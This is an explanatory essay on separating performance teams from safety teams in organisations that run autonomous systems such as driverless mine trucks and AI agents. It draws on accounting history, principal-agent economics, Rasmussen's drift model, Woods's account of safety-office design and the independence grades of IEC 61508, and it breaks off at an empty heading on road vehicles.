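# Separating performance teams from safety teams in organisations that run autonomous control systems

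## What are the two jobs, and what does it mean to separate them?

An autonomous control system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and mining trucks, the software that runs an automated chemical plant, and an AI agent that changes a company's code on its own. The organisations that run these systems want them to do useful work and harm nobody, but these two aims often conflict. One proposal is to make different people responsible for each aim.

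The utility team is accountable for operational performance, such as output, speed, cost and delivery dates. The safety team is accountable for keeping the risk of harm within a set limit. Few companies use these names. The utility team may appear on an organisation chart as production, operations or product, and the safety team as assurance or risk. In a small firm, one person may do both jobs.

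Autonomy moves much of the safety work away from the moment of action. A human driver who sees a pedestrian brakes. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that when a machine takes over the driving, a layer of risk management that people used to supply disappears. A supervisor cannot always replace it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which works before or during operation, from oversight, which works through policy or by reviewing what has already happened. They note that some automated systems, such as the fuel injection in a car engine, act too fast for a person to step in. Somebody has to set the limits for such a system in advance, so safety depends on a decision made, perhaps months earlier, by people with targets to meet.

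A governance failure is a harmful decision that the organisation's own rules and checks should have stopped. For example, managers might raise a truck's speed without the brake test that company rules require before any increase. Advocates of separate teams hope to prevent failures of this kind. People may also die if a brake line bursts because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, but that is an engineering problem rather than a governance failure, however the company arranges its teams.

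### A mine with driverless trucks

The two aims can conflict. In a constructed example, a mine runs driverless haul trucks at up to 40 km/h, and the utility team wants to raise the limit to 50 km/h so that each truck moves more ore per shift. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. At a deceleration of 2 m/s², a truck needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 48 metres from 50 km/h. The 25% increase in speed increases braking distance by about 56%, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

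Suppose also that the truck's sensors reliably detect a parked pickup at 40 metres. At the old limit, the truck stops about 9 metres short of the pickup. At the new limit, it hits the pickup at about 21 km/h. Both figures are optimistic because they ignore the distance the truck travels before its brakes take effect. Nobody at the mine wants a collision, but the utility team would see the extra ore every day and would rarely see the danger, because on most days there is no pickup in the road.

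### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry out a risky step and approve it. Bookkeepers practised it long before engineers did. Stone (1969), in *Antecedents of the Accounting Profession*, traces it to the treasury of ancient Egypt. Stone reports that one scribe recorded on papyrus how much arrived at the warehouse, and another checked the containers on the roof as workers emptied them into the store. If a scribe stole some of the silver or corn in between, the two counts would not match.

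By the early twentieth century the practice was called internal check and appeared in the manuals. Dicksee's *Auditing* (1909) gave an audit three objects: detecting fraud, technical errors and errors of principle. Dicksee thought the searches for fraud and error belonged together, because a fraud can be concealed only by an error of some sort. According to Hay's *Internal control* (1993), American accountants in 1936 still officially defined "internal check and control" as measures to protect cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of the books. In 1949 they widened the definition to include operational efficiency and adherence to management policy. Critics feared that this would increase auditors' legal liability, and in 1958 the profession narrowed the part of internal control that auditors mainly had to examine.

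US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO tells managers to consider having different people approve an operation, hold custody of what it involves, and account for it. For computer systems, it suggests separating design, testing and implementation. These separations are meant to prevent fraud, waste and abuse. Managers with too few staff to separate the duties must design another control.

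Computer scientists had borrowed the idea by the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. Once they do, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* reprints the passage. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial computer systems should enforce separation of duty much as an accounts department does. Specialists held a three-day meeting in response to their paper, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information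 Systems* documents.

### When the danger is an accident

Accident and deception call for rather different checks, though Saltzer and Schroeder mention them in the same sentence. A thief knows about the theft, so requiring a second person helps because the thief must then find an accomplice. GAO accordingly names collusion as the reason separating duties cannot rule out fraud entirely.

Two honest engineers who trained together and use the same simulator can approve each other's mistakes without discussing them. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, describes how this happens in software checking. Checkers who belong to the same company as the developers share its culture and tend to overlook the same things. Peer pressure can delay their reports. Checkers who work side by side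 with the developers also risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". A shared assumption does the same damage as collusion in a fraud, and it is harder to detect because nobody is hiding anything. A second person's approval therefore adds little unless that person has worked through the problem separately.

Dicksee advised auditors to mark corrected figures with a slightly different tick and not to tell the bookkeeper what it meant, which is sensible when the bookkeeper may be a forger. A safety checker, however, usually wants the builder to know what the check looks for. The National Research Council thought the greatest value of checking came from interaction between checkers and developers, with findings reaching the developers while the system was still being built. Ryan and colleagues likewise favour a "just culture", in which people report incidents without fear of blame.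 Too much suspicion between the teams would deprive the safety team of some of its best information.

Someone also has to decide how much risk from a dangerous machine is acceptable, and sign for it. Every moving haul truck carries some chance of killing a person, so a mine that accepted no risk would have to stop running its trucks. Managers may similarly tolerate some theft when stopping it would cost more than the goods are worth, but nobody signs a form permitting it.

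### The four tasks

In a large project, so many people can contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible for it. Ryan and colleagues discuss this as the "problem of many hands", a term from the political ethicist Dennis Thompson. Thompson's proposed remedies include giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies, which requires a list of those responsibilities. Ryan and colleagues work with "role responsibility", meaning the tasks, duties and obligations that attach to a role. They search their models for duties that nobody holds, that two people hold or that conflict.

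The four most important tasks in a safety decision are setting the requirement, building the system, checking it, and accepting the risk that remains. At the mine, they might be divided as follows.

| Task | What it involves at the mine | One team holds all four | Two teams share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | A truck must be able to stop, on a wet road, within the distance at which its sensors detect an obstacle | Utility team | Safety team |
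| Building the system | Fitting brakes and sensors, writing the speed software | Utility team | Utility team |
| Checking it | Measuring how far a loaded truck travels before it stops on a wet ramp | Utility team | Safety team |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Signing for the dangers that remain at the new speed | Head of the utility team | The general manager, who heads both teams, after reading the safety team's findings |

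When a single team does both jobs, an engineer might find that a truck needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h but its sensors can see only 40, so the proposal fails. A colleague then points out that the calculation assumes braking at 2 m/s², a wet-road figure, and that the mine is dry for most of the year. At 2.5 m/s², the truck stops in just under 39 metres and the proposal passes, although trucks will still need 48 metres when it rains. Nobody has lied, but the team has rewritten the requirement to suit the system, judged its own revision adequate and accepted the risk, possibly all in one meeting.

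With two teams, the wet-road figure belongs to a braking specialist in the safety team. That specialist is the technical authority, the person or office that owns a technical requirement and alone may waive it. The utility team cannot change the figure by itself, but it can still get its 50 km/h. It can buy longer-range sensors, produce wet-ramp tests in which the brakes exceed 2 m/s², or ask for a waiver, perhaps for the dry months only. A waiver is formal permission to operate without meeting a requirement. If the safety team is satisfied, the general manager makes the risk acceptance, which is a named person's recorded decision to operate with a known remaining risk.

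The evidence for that signature usually comes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Ryan and colleagues, a good safety case shows that the makers and operators have taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Some risk remains even then, so deciding whether to accept it is a separate task, even after the system passes a test.

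Checking a system involves both verification and validation. The National Research Council defines verification as establishing that the system matches its specification, and validation as establishing that it meets the operational goals. A truck that stops within the 40 metres its specification allows passes verification. The same truck fails validation if its sensors detect a person on foot only at 25 metres, because it may not stop in time. The fault is then in the requirement, which somebody wrote with pickups in mind. Builders still have to test their own work when there is a separate checker. The council counted developers who test their own code as checkers too, and treated the independent team as an addition to them.

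### The four parts of independence

Independence is how little the safety team's reporting line, budget, information and careers depend on the utility team. It affects how freely the safety team can contradict the utility team, and separating the two on an organisation chart does not guarantee it. The first three correspond roughly to the National Research Council's managerial, financial and technical independence, and NASA still describes the independence of its software checkers in nearly the same categories.

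The reporting line determines who can give the safety team orders. Under the council's definition, managerially independent checkers belong to an organisation outside the one that develops the system. They choose which parts of the system to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work within the project's overall timetable, and which problems to pursue. The council also wanted them to present findings to the developers and to the management above at the same time, so that the developers could not soften the news first. At the mine, the safety team therefore answers to the general manager, not the head of production.

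Even with a good reporting line, a safety team can lose its independence through its budget or its access to information. If the wet-ramp tests come out of the production budget, the head of production can postpone them to the next quarter without disputing their value. A team that sees only the utility team's monthly summary of braking performance will tend to reach the utility team's conclusions. The council wanted checkers to form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Where sharing tools was unavoidable, it wanted extra tests on them, so that a fault in a common simulator would not hide a fault in the software.

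The council's scheme has no separate heading for careers, though its remarks on peer pressure nearly cover them. Such a heading would include who appraises and promotes the safety staff, and where they expect to work next. A braking specialist who hopes for a post in production has a reason to accept the 39-metre figure.

A team can be independent in one way but not in another. When the council studied the shuttle programme, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and so was outside the programme's chain of command. But the shuttle programme paid for part of the office's checking work, and the council concluded that the office was not financially independent. Similarly, an embedded safety engineer, a safety specialist who works inside the utility team, may report to someone outside that team and still be influenced by the colleagues sitting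 nearby. Safety standards sort such arrangements into grades.

### Inside the company and outside it

A regulator, a public body with legal powers over the company, can also act as a check. Ryan and colleagues note that a safety case may need independent scrutiny of this kind. A regulator's staff do not depend on the mine for their budget or promotions, so in those respects they are freer than any internal team. But they have less information, because they know largely what the company files and what they find on visits. An inspector may approve the mine's speed rules in March and not return for a year, whereas the safety team is on site when somebody suggests 50 km/h.

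Two teams can be largely separate within one organisation. According to the National Research Council, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine programme and a different laboratory check it. In a business, however, internal separation can free the safety team from the performance team but not from the company's commercial pressures. Both teams depend on the same revenue, and at a mine, the general manager above them also wants the ore moved. The council observed that a company's internal checkers stay subject to "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency" even when they report to a different level of management.

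The proposal to separate the two jobs concerns a company's internal organisation. Regulators matter mainly because they can require a company to separate the jobs and inspect whether the separation works.

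## Why divide the two jobs, and what does dividing them cost?

One argument for separate teams is that a manager responsible for both output and safety has a reason to neglect safety if the company bases pay only on what it can measure. A mining company, for example, can weigh the ore its trucks move each day, but it cannot count the collisions that a careful manager prevented.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this worry mathematically. Their opening example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which opponents argued would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to her students in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

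The model has an employer and a worker who divides time between tasks. For a manager at the mine, let t₁ be the hours spent on output and t₂ the hours spent on safety. The work costs the manager C(t₁ + t₂) in effort. This cost depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The company sees only an imperfect measurement of each result:

x₁ = μ₁(t₁) + ε₁ and x₂ = μ₂(t₂) + ε₂

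Here μ is the average result of the time spent, and ε is a random error with variance σ². The company pays a salary β plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured output and α₂ for each unit of measured safety. The manager dislikes uncertain pay, and r measures how strongly. If the two errors are unrelated, the job is worth this much to the manager:

α₁μ₁(t₁) + α₂μ₂(t₂) + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

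The manager chooses the hours that make this sum as large as possible. A manager who spends time on both tasks will divide it so that a few more minutes would earn the same extra bonus on either one:

α₁μ₁′(t₁) = α₂μ₂′(t₂)

The company knows the manager will respond this way, so it sets the bonus rates to maximise its benefit from both tasks minus the manager's effort and the cost of the uncertainty in the manager's pay.

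### A manager with ten hours

Suppose a haul-truck manager works a ten-hour day, and the measured result of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The condition above then becomes t₁/t₂ = (α₁/α₂)². If the mine pays twice as much for a unit of output as for a unit of safety, the manager spends four times as long on output as on safety, which means eight hours on output and two on safety.

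| Bonus per unit of output | Bonus per unit of safety | Hours on output | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 5 | 5 |
| $200 | $100 | 8 | 2 |
| $300 | $100 | 9 | 1 |
| $300 | $0 | 10 | 0 |

When the mine raises the output bonus from $200 to $300 and leaves the safety bonus unchanged, the manager spends half as much time on safety, because an hour on output now pays more than it did. This can happen even if the manager is neither greedy nor careless.

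The mine could restore the even split by paying $300 for safety too, but it has no good way to measure safety. If it counts collisions, a careless manager may go years without one while a careful manager has one in the first month, so the bonus depends largely on luck. In the model, the cost of that uncertainty is ½rα₂²σ₂², so tripling the safety bonus multiplies the cost by nine, and the company has to cover the increase through salary. If the mine counts completed inspections instead, luck matters less, but the manager gets paid for inspections whether or not they make the trucks safer.

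When a company cannot measure safety at all, it can protect the time spent on safety only by lowering the bonus for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is so important that the whole job is worthless without it, the best contract within their model is a flat salary, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide that time as their employer asks. They saw similar reasoning in fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. The company did not want these managers to raise this month's sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value.

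### Splitting the job

A flat salary protects safety but removes the reward for moving more ore. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers can do better by giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with a strong bonus, and the other the remaining tasks, with a weaker bonus and a lighter load. This holds even if the two workers are equally able. At the mine, the production manager could earn $300 per unit of output without taking time away from safety, because a salaried safety manager now does that work.

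They also conclude that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. A worker whose pay depends on an unreliable measurement bears some risk, and the employer has to compensate for it. If two workers are answerable for the same measurement, the employer pays that compensation twice.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the employer can group tasks in any way, that each task is small, that measurement errors in different tasks are unrelated, and that time spent on one task never makes another easier. The last assumption may fail at a real mine, where a manager who drives the haul road to find out why trucks are queuing may also notice a pothole that could damage them. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed".

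The assumption that matters most for safety is that the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a factory worker paid by the piece may always be able to work faster by taking less care. The production manager can do the same by sending out trucks with mud on their sensors. The danger comes from how the manager does the production work, not from time taken away from safety work. Giving safety to somebody else may then make matters worse, because the production manager has a large output bonus and can now regard the mud as the safety team's problem.

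Companies usually guard against this by keeping line managers, the people who run operations, responsible for safety. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes how this accountability commonly gives managers the final say on safety decisions in their own areas. That keeps the production manager interested in the mud, but it also leaves those decisions with someone who earns a bonus for output.

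One solution is to divide the four tasks of a safety decision between the teams, with each task still having one owner. The production manager can be responsible for running the trucks within their limits, including keeping the sensors clean, so a muddy sensor counts against production. The safety team can be responsible for setting the limits and checking that the trucks meet them.

### Two advocates

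A company needs facts before it can set a sensible limit. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two people who argue opposite sides may gather more information than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the reasoning in *Sequential Advocacy*. An employer can see which decision came out of an investigation more easily than it can verify the evidence, so it ties the investigator's reward to the decision. But evidence for a proposal and evidence against it cancel out, so an investigator who finds both gets the same decision, and the same reward, as one who finds nothing.

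Suppose the mine might raise its speed limit from 40 km/h to 50, lower it to 30, or leave it alone. An analyst can look for evidence supporting a higher limit, such as brakes that perform better than expected, and for evidence supporting a lower one, such as sensors that lose range in dust. Each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. If exactly one search succeeds, the mine changes the limit in that direction. Otherwise the limit stays at 40.

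An analyst who makes one search has a 50% chance of changing the limit. An analyst who makes both has a 25% chance of finding only the evidence for a higher limit and a 25% chance of finding only the evidence for a lower one, which again totals 50%. The second $1,000 search therefore gains the analyst nothing. A bonus for leaving the limit at 40 would not help, because the analyst could earn it without doing any work. If the mine pays more for one change than for the other, the analyst has a reason to look only for evidence that supports the better-paid change.

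Now suppose the mine hires two people and promises each of them $4,000 if the limit moves in their direction. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Each person's expected pay is therefore $1,000, just enough to cover the effort, so the mine gets both searches.

The order of the searches also matters. If the second investigator starts only after the first has reported, the employer can set the second reward based on what the first found and avoid overpaying. Beniers and colleagues give the example of government budgets, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. At the mine, the utility team could present its case for 50 km/h before the safety team looked for reasons against it. Searching in sequence makes the decision slower or, when time is short, yields less information.

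The argument for advocates weakens if the general manager can recognise a thorough investigation, because the mine could then pay one analyst for thoroughness, whatever the decision. Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. In a real company, a production manager who learned about the dust would have a reason to keep quiet. So would a safety engineer who received a bonus for every restriction and found that the brakes were excellent.

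In practice, a separate safety team may also have much less information than the people it is supposed to challenge. Truck logs, repair records and operators' complaints all reach the utility team first. Suppose the utility team's search still succeeds half the time, but the safety team, working from monthly summaries, succeeds only one time in ten. The limit then has a 45% chance of rising, up from 25%, and a 5% chance of falling, down from 25%. The trucks are no safer than before, but the general manager hears less of the safety team's side of the argument and may mistake its silence for evidence that the trucks are safe.

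### Drift towards the limit

A company can also reach a dangerous position through many small decisions, none of which looks worth investigating. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this happens. Workers and managers have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three boundaries beyond which the company goes out of business, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload, but both pressures tend to move it towards the safety boundary.

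An organisation can drift towards the boundary of safe operation without anyone planning it. People constantly try small changes, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid, and they keep the ones that save money or effort. Campaigns for a better "safety culture" push against this drift. People also have to judge where the boundary lies, and it may be closer than they think.

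Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen says the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl also happened because organisations under cost pressure moved systematically towards an accident, not because unrelated errors happened to coincide.

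The mine could lose its safety margin through separate decisions by three groups. At 40 km/h, its trucks stop with about 9 metres to spare. After a breakdown puts the mine behind schedule, the dispatch office raises the limit to 43 km/h, and the stopping distance grows from 31 metres to just under 36. To save time, the maintenance crew begins cleaning the sensors every second shift, and their range falls from 40 metres to 36. Then the purchasing office buys cheaper brake linings, which reduce deceleration from 2 m/s² to 1.9. The truck now needs 37.5 metres to stop, which is more than the sensors' range, so it will hit the pickup. Each group has used a few metres that it believed were spare. A single safety team that had to approve any change affecting the margin would at least have added up the losses.

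*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns this account into a computer simulation, in which the pressures Rasmussen named are enough to make an organisation drift much as he described. The simulation cannot establish how often these pressures cause drift in real companies.

### When the exception becomes normal

People sometimes know they have departed from a safety rule and carry on because nothing bad has happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which people come to regard an unsafe practice as normal because they repeat it without a disaster. The people involved may be competent and sincere. Vaughan contrasted them with "amoral calculators", who weigh danger against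 profit and knowingly choose profit.

Past success is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of a collision on each shift was 1 in 10,000 under the old speed limit and is 1 in 1,000 under the new one. The chance of 100 shifts without a collision is about 99% at the old limit and about 90% at the new one, so a collision-free run is almost as likely even though the risk per shift is ten times higher. The people who worked those shifts may still see them as proof that the old limit was too cautious.

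Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms behind this process: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, "structural secrecy", and the weakening of independent oversight. Structural secrecy means that an organisation's ordinary division into departments and ranks keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. In their September 2026 paper, they argue that all four now affect companies developing advanced AI. Commercial and national rivalry creates the pressure. Developers treat good benchmark scores and previous releases without a catastrophe as evidence of safety. Warnings from safety researchers may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

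Barkett and colleagues recommend making the authority to halt a release independent of the authority to ship it. The safety organisation would report through managers who are not responsible for release dates, and the managers who wanted to ship could not overrule it. This would give it stop authority, the power to halt an operation or block a release without the utility team's consent. Barkett and colleagues also want a release to reach more users only after someone has produced positive evidence that this is safe, not merely because nobody has proved it dangerous.

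Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical disasters, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, partly because investigators had documented them so well. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift can work, but not how often it ends in an accident. They also acknowledge that the departures of safety researchers from AI companies, and the companies' revisions to their safety policies, could be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions rather than drifting. They propose checking whether a company's policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

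Barkett and colleagues' list of mechanisms also contains an argument against separate teams. If ordinary divisions between departments already keep warnings from the right people, dividing safety from performance adds another boundary that a warning may fail to cross. Separation may therefore strengthen oversight while worsening secrecy. They partly address this by asking that safety staff also report their findings outside the company and that managers answer formal objections in writing.

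### When checks become paperwork

A separate safety team's work can also drift away from preventing injuries. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish the prevention of injury from "safety work", the activities a company carries out in the name of safety. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. An audit, for example, may prevent an injury, but that is only part of its purpose. They observe that companies often do safety work for reasons that have little to do with how safely the operation runs.

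The blog post *smoke screen safety* criticises this scheme, which divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the company values safety, and demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the workplace. The post argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these. The distinction is still useful for the mine. A form certifying that somebody cleaned the sensors is administrative, whereas a washing station beside the fuel pumps is physical. The crew could sign every form without cleaning anything, so a perfect record doesn't guarantee clean sensors.

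Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, report that safety professionals concentrate on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and find it harder to bring about physical changes. Many could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, whose common tasks included checking compliance, writing procedures and conducting audits. They add that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety outcomes.

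This is a serious objection to creating a safety department and assuming it will do some good, but it is weaker against a department that owns requirements and can stop work. If managers can ignore a safety team's advice, the team may have little to do except keep records. The authority to stop work is not enough by itself, because a team that can block a release only when a form is missing will spend its time checking forms.

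The rules may also describe the job badly. Rasmussen notes that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly. Provan and colleagues contrast "centralised control", in which specialists decide in advance what is safe and then look for departures, with "guided adaptability", in which specialists help workers adjust safely to unforeseen conditions. A distant safety team is likely to lean towards centralised control because it can read the rulebook more easily than it can watch the work. It may then record a sensible adjustment as a violation and overlook a dangerous practice that the rulebook allows.

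### A safety office that can object but cannot help

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, staff of the US Congress asked several outsiders to comment on NASA's plans for its safety office. One of them was David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations cope with surprises. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) recalls being caught off guard when they asked him how to design such an office.

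Woods describes the safety office's difficulty as "cold water and an empty gun". The office pours cold water on a project by raising questions that halt progress. Its gun is empty because it has little to offer when managers ask what they should do about the danger, given their deadlines. After a while, the managers learn to work around the office. An accident may restore its influence for a time, but the memory fades and the pressure to produce returns. Woods adds that spending on safety matters most when an organisation can least afford it, because that is when the pressure is highest.

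At the mine, a safety engineer might reject the 50 km/h proposal because the trucks could not stop in time on a wet road. The head of production might then ask for another way to meet the quarter's target. If the engineer has no budget or staff to test alternatives, the discussion ends, and next time the head of production may ask for the engineer's opinion later or not at all. An engineer who could pay for wet-ramp tests or a trial of longer-range sensors would be more useful and would probably hear about the next proposal sooner.

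Woods concluded that a safety organisation has to meet four requirements:

- **Independent:** it can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. It needs funding that does not pass through the managers it questions, and leaders whom somebody outside the normal chain of command appoints and holds to account.
- **Involved:** it takes part in everyday decisions. Woods suggests that it own technical standards, grant waivers, join readiness reviews and help decide what counts as an anomaly.
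- **Informed:** it actively finds out how people do the work, and how the work is changing.
- **Informative:** it uses what it learns to change how the organisation sees its risks and where it spends money to reduce them.

Woods points out that these requirements conflict. Engineers who attend every planning meeting learn a great deal, but they also help to form the plans and may find it hard to criticise them later, while those who stay away remain independent but lose touch with the work. A safety director who works alongside the chief executive can influence senior decisions, but may know little about what happens on the night shift. The safety office can also lose access when its findings are unwelcome, because managers who feel threatened by it can keep it busy counting things that do not matter. Woods expects "constructive tension" at best and thinks that senior managers will sometimes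 try to dominate the safety office, so the office has to be designed to survive those periods.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom want each task to have one owner, because making two people bear the same risk is expensive. Woods, by contrast, wants the safety office's work to overlap with that of other units, and accepts that this will look inefficient when money is short. Woods compares safety to a fishery, which captains can ruin even when each acts sensibly, and cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities often manage such resources through several overlapping authorities, with no single one in charge.

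The economic model and Woods's account disagree partly about whether a second responsible person adds knowledge. The model treats that person only as an added cost, while Woods's account allows that they may notice something the first person missed. A company can accommodate both views by giving each decision a single owner and letting several people examine the evidence.

### Three ways to place the safety staff

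A company that wants a safety team has to decide where its members will sit and who will manage them. It can put them in a separate office. It can embed them in the utility team as safety engineers managed by the head of that team. Or it can embed them in the utility team but have them report to a separate safety line, a chain of safety managers that leads to the top of the company. These arrangements might compare as follows at the mine, judged by Woods's four requirements.

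| Requirement | Separate office | Embedded, reporting to the utility team | Embedded, reporting to a safety line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Strong, if the general manager controls its budget and careers | Weak, because the head of production controls both | Fairly strong, though daily colleagues still exert pressure |
| Involved | Weak, because it often sees a plan only when the plan is finished | Strong | Strong |
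| Informed | Relies on reports and visits | Sees the work directly | Sees the work directly and can compare notes with other sites |
| Informative | Can reach the general manager, but may have little to report | Knows the problems, but the head of production can hold back the news | Can take first-hand knowledge to the general manager |

If a maintenance crew cuts sensor cleaning to every second shift, a separate safety office may not find out until its next audit, or even then if the crew still signs the old form. An engineer who works beside the crew could notice within days. But if that engineer reports to the head of production, who approved the change to save time, raising the problem means criticising the boss. Reporting to the safety line instead lets the engineer raise it with someone whose bonus does not depend on the time saved.

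Embedding a safety engineer in the performance team makes the most sense when the system changes quickly. A separate safety office has time to study a speed limit that may stay the same for years, but software engineers may change the program that steers the trucks every week, and a reviewer who sees only the finished version has to work out what changed and why. A safety engineer who was there when the team chose the design already knows, and can object before the team has spent months on it. However, the embedded engineer may come to share the team's assumptions.

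Embedding safety engineers at each site but having them report to separate safety managers therefore seems the best starting point for most large operators, although this judgement rests on Woods's criteria and the economic arguments, not on accident counts under each arrangement. It is expensive, because every site needs its own engineer and the safety managers must understand the work well enough to back that engineer in a dispute. It can also strain relations on site, since production staff may stop confiding in an engineer they suspect of repeating what they say to another manager.

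A company can reduce these problems by also keeping a small central group. At the mine, the braking specialist who owns the wet-road requirement could work centrally, away from the daily argument about tonnage, while embedded engineers watch the trucks and report what they see. Moving the engineers between sites every few years would make them less likely to adopt one team's habits, though they would lose some local knowledge. Safety managers also have to control the engineers' appraisals and promotions, or the engineers will in effect work for production.

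## How much independence do safety standards require, in the company and in the machine?

Most safety standards require checkers to be more independent of the people whose work they check when a mistake could do more harm. A colleague can check the work if a mistake might cause a minor injury, but the checker must come from a separate organisation if a mistake might kill many people.

### The general rule

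The best-known version of this rule is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Several industries have adapted it for their own use. The rule governs the functional safety assessment, in which one or more people judge how safe the system is. An early draft (IEC, 1997) gave assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant information, and required an assessment before anyone is exposed to the danger. The assessors finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

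An assessor can have one of three degrees of independence. An independent person did not do the work and is not responsible for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

The independence required depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. A rarely used emergency shutdown may fail at most once in 10 demands at SIL 1, and at most once in 10,000 at SIL 4. Under the 2010 edition's rule, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains it, an independent person may carry out the assessment at SIL 1 or 2, though an independent department is preferable at SIL 2. An independent department may do it at SIL 3, though an independent organisation is preferable, and SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

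The 1997 draft lists factors that favour the stricter option: little experience with similar designs, complexity, new technology, and a design that is novel or not standardised. For hazard analysis, operation and later modifications, it grades independence by the possible harm, from a minor injury to very many deaths. The draft allowed a company to choose less independence than the tables recommended if it recorded its reasons. The 2010 table that Yokogawa reprints labels the same grades "minimum required" or "insufficient".

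An in-house unit can qualify as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from the developers', according to a note from the standard that Omron reprints in *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. But a small firm may have to hire outsiders even to get an independent department.

Outside assessors may also see very little. Lundteigen writes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that one or two people typically spend a few days preparing for an assessment and a day or two on site, and that they spot-check the main documents.

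Intertek reports in *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) that companies often discover too late that they need more independence. By then the assessors may already be working inside the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but a company can avoid the problem by choosing its assessor at the start.

The 2010 edition still applies. IEC closed voting on a third edition on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 1997 text left each industry to decide how independent verification should be. The new edition would therefore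 require independence in the everyday checking that comes before assessment, as well as in the assessment itself.

The grades are harder to apply to machine learning. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) point out that the standard's recommended software methods are meant for programs that somebody wrote line by line, and that image classifiers and similar models commonly get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, far more than SIL 4 allows. They propose that the company argue in a safety case that its chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system. An independent assessor would then have to judge that argument, which takes more expertise than checking whether the company followed a table.

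### Road vehicles and autonomous products

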